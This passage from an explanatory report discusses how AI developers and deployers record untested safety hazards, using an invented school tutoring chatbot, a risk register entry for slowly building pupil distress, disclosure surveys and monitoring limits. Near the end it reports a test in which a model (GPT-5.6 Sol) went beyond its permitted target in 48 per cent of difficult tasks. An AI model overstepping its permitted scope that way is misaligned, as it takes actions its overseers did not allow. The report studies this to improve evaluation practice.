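2. the tests, and the hazards that each one adequately reaches
3. the hazards that the developer left out, with a reason for each that someone could dispute
4. the names of the people who decided, and the date
5. any other evidence that partly covers the gap
6. the name of the person responsible for the remaining risk

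The fifth item needs the most care, because borrowed evidence often covers less than it seems to. Suppose the company built its chatbot on Claude Fable 5 and relied on the developer's own tests for conversations about self-harm. In the system card for that model, Anthropic reported that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse, and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with the problem. A system prompt gives a model standing instructions before each conversation. The tutoring company would write its own, so its pupils could still get the worse responses.

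### A register entry for slow distress

Suppose the school wants to open the chatbot to a second year group in early January, but the company won't finish testing four-week histories until February. This is the company's entry for the untested hazard. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A pupil's distress builds over several sessions, and no responsible adult knows. |
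| Source | The STPA tables, under "alert the counsellor: not given" |
| Untested claim | When warning signs build up over four weeks, the counsellor gets an alert within a day of the last sign in at least 90 cases out of 100. |
| Reason for omission | The existing test uses new accounts with no history. The company found no public test that fits, and its own will finish on 5 February. |
| Other evidence | The filter caught 197 of 200 disclosures made within one session. This is no evidence about gradual distress. |
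| Interim safeguard | Form tutors talk privately, once a fortnight, with every pupil who uses the chatbot. No further year groups join. |
| Monitoring signal | Every Friday, the counsellor counts the pupils whom staff, parents or friends have reported as distressed, who used the chatbot in the past four weeks, and for whom the filter sent no alert. A single case reopens this entry the same day. |
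| Owner | Ruth Adeyemi, the company's head of pupil safety, who can switch the chatbot off without asking anyone |
| Remaining risk accepted by | The head of the school, in writing, on 14 December, after parents had seen this entry |
| Review date | 12 February, the last day before half-term. If nobody completes the review, the chatbot closes to pupils until somebody does. |

An outsider can check the reason given for the omission, which they couldn't do if it were just "low priority". The interim safeguard doesn't depend on the filter. A second program that also read one message at a time would miss the same pupils the filter misses.

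A monitoring count of zero is no reason to cancel the February test, because the filter may have missed pupils without any adult noticing. If it misses two pupils before half-term, and the adults around each of them have an even chance of noticing, there is a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent chance that the count stays at zero.

The review date matters because decisions to accept a risk tend to stay in force after the facts behind them have changed. The UK's AI Security Institute relied on such a decision when it gave its agents internet access. If that decision had had an expiry date, someone would have had to decide again whether to accept the risk.

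### What developers and testers disclose now

Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark list the risks it covers and the risks it excludes. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they surveyed, they found that 72 (34 per cent) explicitly specify "the risks they uncover". Their examples are mostly limitations, such as test questions that may have leaked into training data, so it isn't clear whether they counted benchmarks that name the risks they cover or ones that admit what they miss. Far more benchmarks (94 per cent) acknowledge some kind of uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. A general warning that no test is perfect applies to every test, so it can't help a school choose between two chatbots.

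Companies' safety frameworks are not much better at explaining exclusions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a company from Abu Dhabi, scored above 10 per cent for explaining why they had excluded a type of risk. (The reviewers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped with G42's framework.) OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but didn't explain how the excluded risks failed to meet them. Cohere said it left out nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity". That makes the size of those risks uncertain and doesn't show that they are small, but critics can at least dispute it. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. The scores reflect written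 commitments, not what the companies do, and some companies have since revised their frameworks.

For individual evaluations, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard set of disclosures. Evaluators should state their justifications, assumptions and limitations, and describe six things:

- who they are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and which parts of the system they excluded
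- how they did it, and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how they were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can send corrections

The checklist also includes a question about what changes would make the evaluation obsolete. Staufer and colleagues read 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025, and found no answer to it in any of them. Seven reports covered the evaluators' resources or access, and three covered selection, contracts or conflicts of interest. The checklist has no question about the full list of hazards behind the choice of tests or about who is responsible for the remaining risk, so the tutoring company would still have to add both to the card.

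Two system cards from 2026 show what developers now volunteer. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says its standard safety tests cover its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. It reports results for single requests and longer conversations separately. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI identifies which of its alignment tests it built after training and keeps a dated log of changes to the text. These statements help a reader interpret the tests, but they don't list the hazards that the company considered and rejected. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote *Audit Cards*, and Mike Hardy, both at Stanford, pointed out that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI performed its evaluations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

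Adding "Not tested" as an answer on the forms would be a small but helpful change. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card on which some questions have three possible answers: the model resists the attack, it is vulnerable, or "Not tested". With the third option, readers don't have to guess what a blank means. But for attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation, the card has only a checkbox, and an empty one could mean that the model failed or that nobody tested it.

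### What should reopen the list

Even a good record goes out of date when the system or its users change. The company can decide in advance which events will prompt it to review the hazard list again.

| Event | Invented example | What to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| A new ability | The chatbot can now speak aloud. | Private details that others at home may overhear; pupils' attachment to a voice |
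| A new group of users | The school wants to include 11-year-olds. | Every test written in the language of older teenagers |
| A new tool or memory feature | The memory now keeps a year of sessions instead of a month. | Shared tablets; old secrets that resurface |
| An incident, here or elsewhere | A rival's chatbot leaves a pupil's warning out of its summary. | Slow distress |
| A surprising finding | A tester sees two writing styles on one account. | Every claim that assumes one pupil per account |

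The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains similar triggers for the largest developers. Signatories run lighter tests at points they define themselves, for example when more people get access or a model gains new tools. They also reassess their whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it inadequate, which can include a near miss involving another company's similar model. Each update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why. Stelling and colleagues note that without one, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise. The tutoring company should keep deleted entries in its register for the same reason.

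A yearly review would be too infrequent for the tutoring company, because the model behind its chatbot can change several times a year, and some changes can make it worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The company should rerun its tests whenever the supplier changes the model, even if it hasn't changed the chatbot itself.

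OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in shows what reopening the list can produce. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A failure that common would have been easy to find earlier with such a test.

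### What monitoring can detect after release

Incidents and surprising findings reopen the list only if somebody notices them. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected practitioners' views on monitoring for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. They did not measure how many problems monitoring catches, so the report describes the difficulties but not how large they are.

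Monitoring can show whether a system still works as intended and reveal outputs and consequences that nobody foresaw. Some faults, such as relying on outdated information, may appear only in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The tutoring company's logs would quickly show that an alert had sat unopened since Friday, or that false alerts had doubled after an update.

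Missed alerts are much harder to count, because the company would need to know which pupils were in danger. Rao, Keller and colleagues report that such correct answers often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. Some changes also emerge only over long periods, so detecting them takes more logging and patience.

The logs may not even show who is using the system. One workshop participant pointed out that the stakes change if the users are children, and the invented company can't tell which sister is holding the tablet. It also can't be sure what a pupil intends when he types a line about death, which may come from his English homework. Pop-up surveys don't solve the problem, since another participant expected people to ignore them or answer only when unhappy. They would probably miss the lonely pupils too.

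Some harms don't show up in any single conversation. If a chatbot made pupils at 500 schools slightly less likely to confide in a friend, the company could detect the change only by comparing those schools with similar ones that don't use the chatbot.

Closer monitoring also creates a privacy risk. To spot distress that builds over a month, a person or program has to read a month of a teenager's private messages, and a leak of those messages is another hazard on the company's list. This is partly why the register entry relies on form tutors and a weekly count.

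### Objections to publishing the gaps

Publishing a gap in testing can help an attacker. If a developer announces that it hasn't tested its safeguards in Yoruba, anyone who wants help with a weapon knows which language to try. But this objection applies only to hazards somebody could exploit, and the entry on slow distress doesn't seem to give an attacker anything useful.

For the other hazards, the developer can publish the general category and give the details in confidence to a regulator or an outside evaluator. The EU's Code already works this way for safety frameworks, which signatories must show unredacted to the AI Office within five business days of confirming them. Staufer and colleagues describe redaction as a simple, well-established way to protect sensitive information. The public version should still state that a confidential entry exists, who has read it and when they will review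 it. The evaluator also needs the right to say publicly that a serious gap remains, which some evaluators' contracts don't allow.

Lawyers may have a stronger objection, because an entry in the register is written proof that the company knew about a hazard and launched anyway. Rao, Keller and colleagues list legal exposure among the reasons companies avoid disclosure. Stelling and colleagues reply that the exposure reflects the accountability that public commitments are supposed to create. That is a fair answer about what companies owe the public, but companies still have an incentive to write less. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to a million dollars when a large developer violates its own framework, so a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one.

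Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring every developer to keep a register, so that honest companies would not be the only ones with something to hand over in court. They could also adapt the EU Code's rule that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing". That rule doesn't cover untested hazards, and it wouldn't protect a careless company. Keeping no register offers less protection than it seems to, since the tutoring company's minutes already show that it knew about the lonely pupils. A judge would probably look more favourably on an entry with a reason, a safeguard and a review date than on minutes showing that the team moved on.

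Long registers can also become a formality, as most of the risk sections on Hugging Face's model cards did. A company could write "out of scope" 200 times. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that fuller reporting takes up the time of evaluators who already have too little. The tutoring company could write full entries only for hazards it rates high and give the rest one line each.

An outside evaluator can then check whether the monitoring is being done by picking a few entries at random, phoning their owners and asking for last week's figures. If nobody is monitoring 10 of the 40 entries, a random check of five has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.
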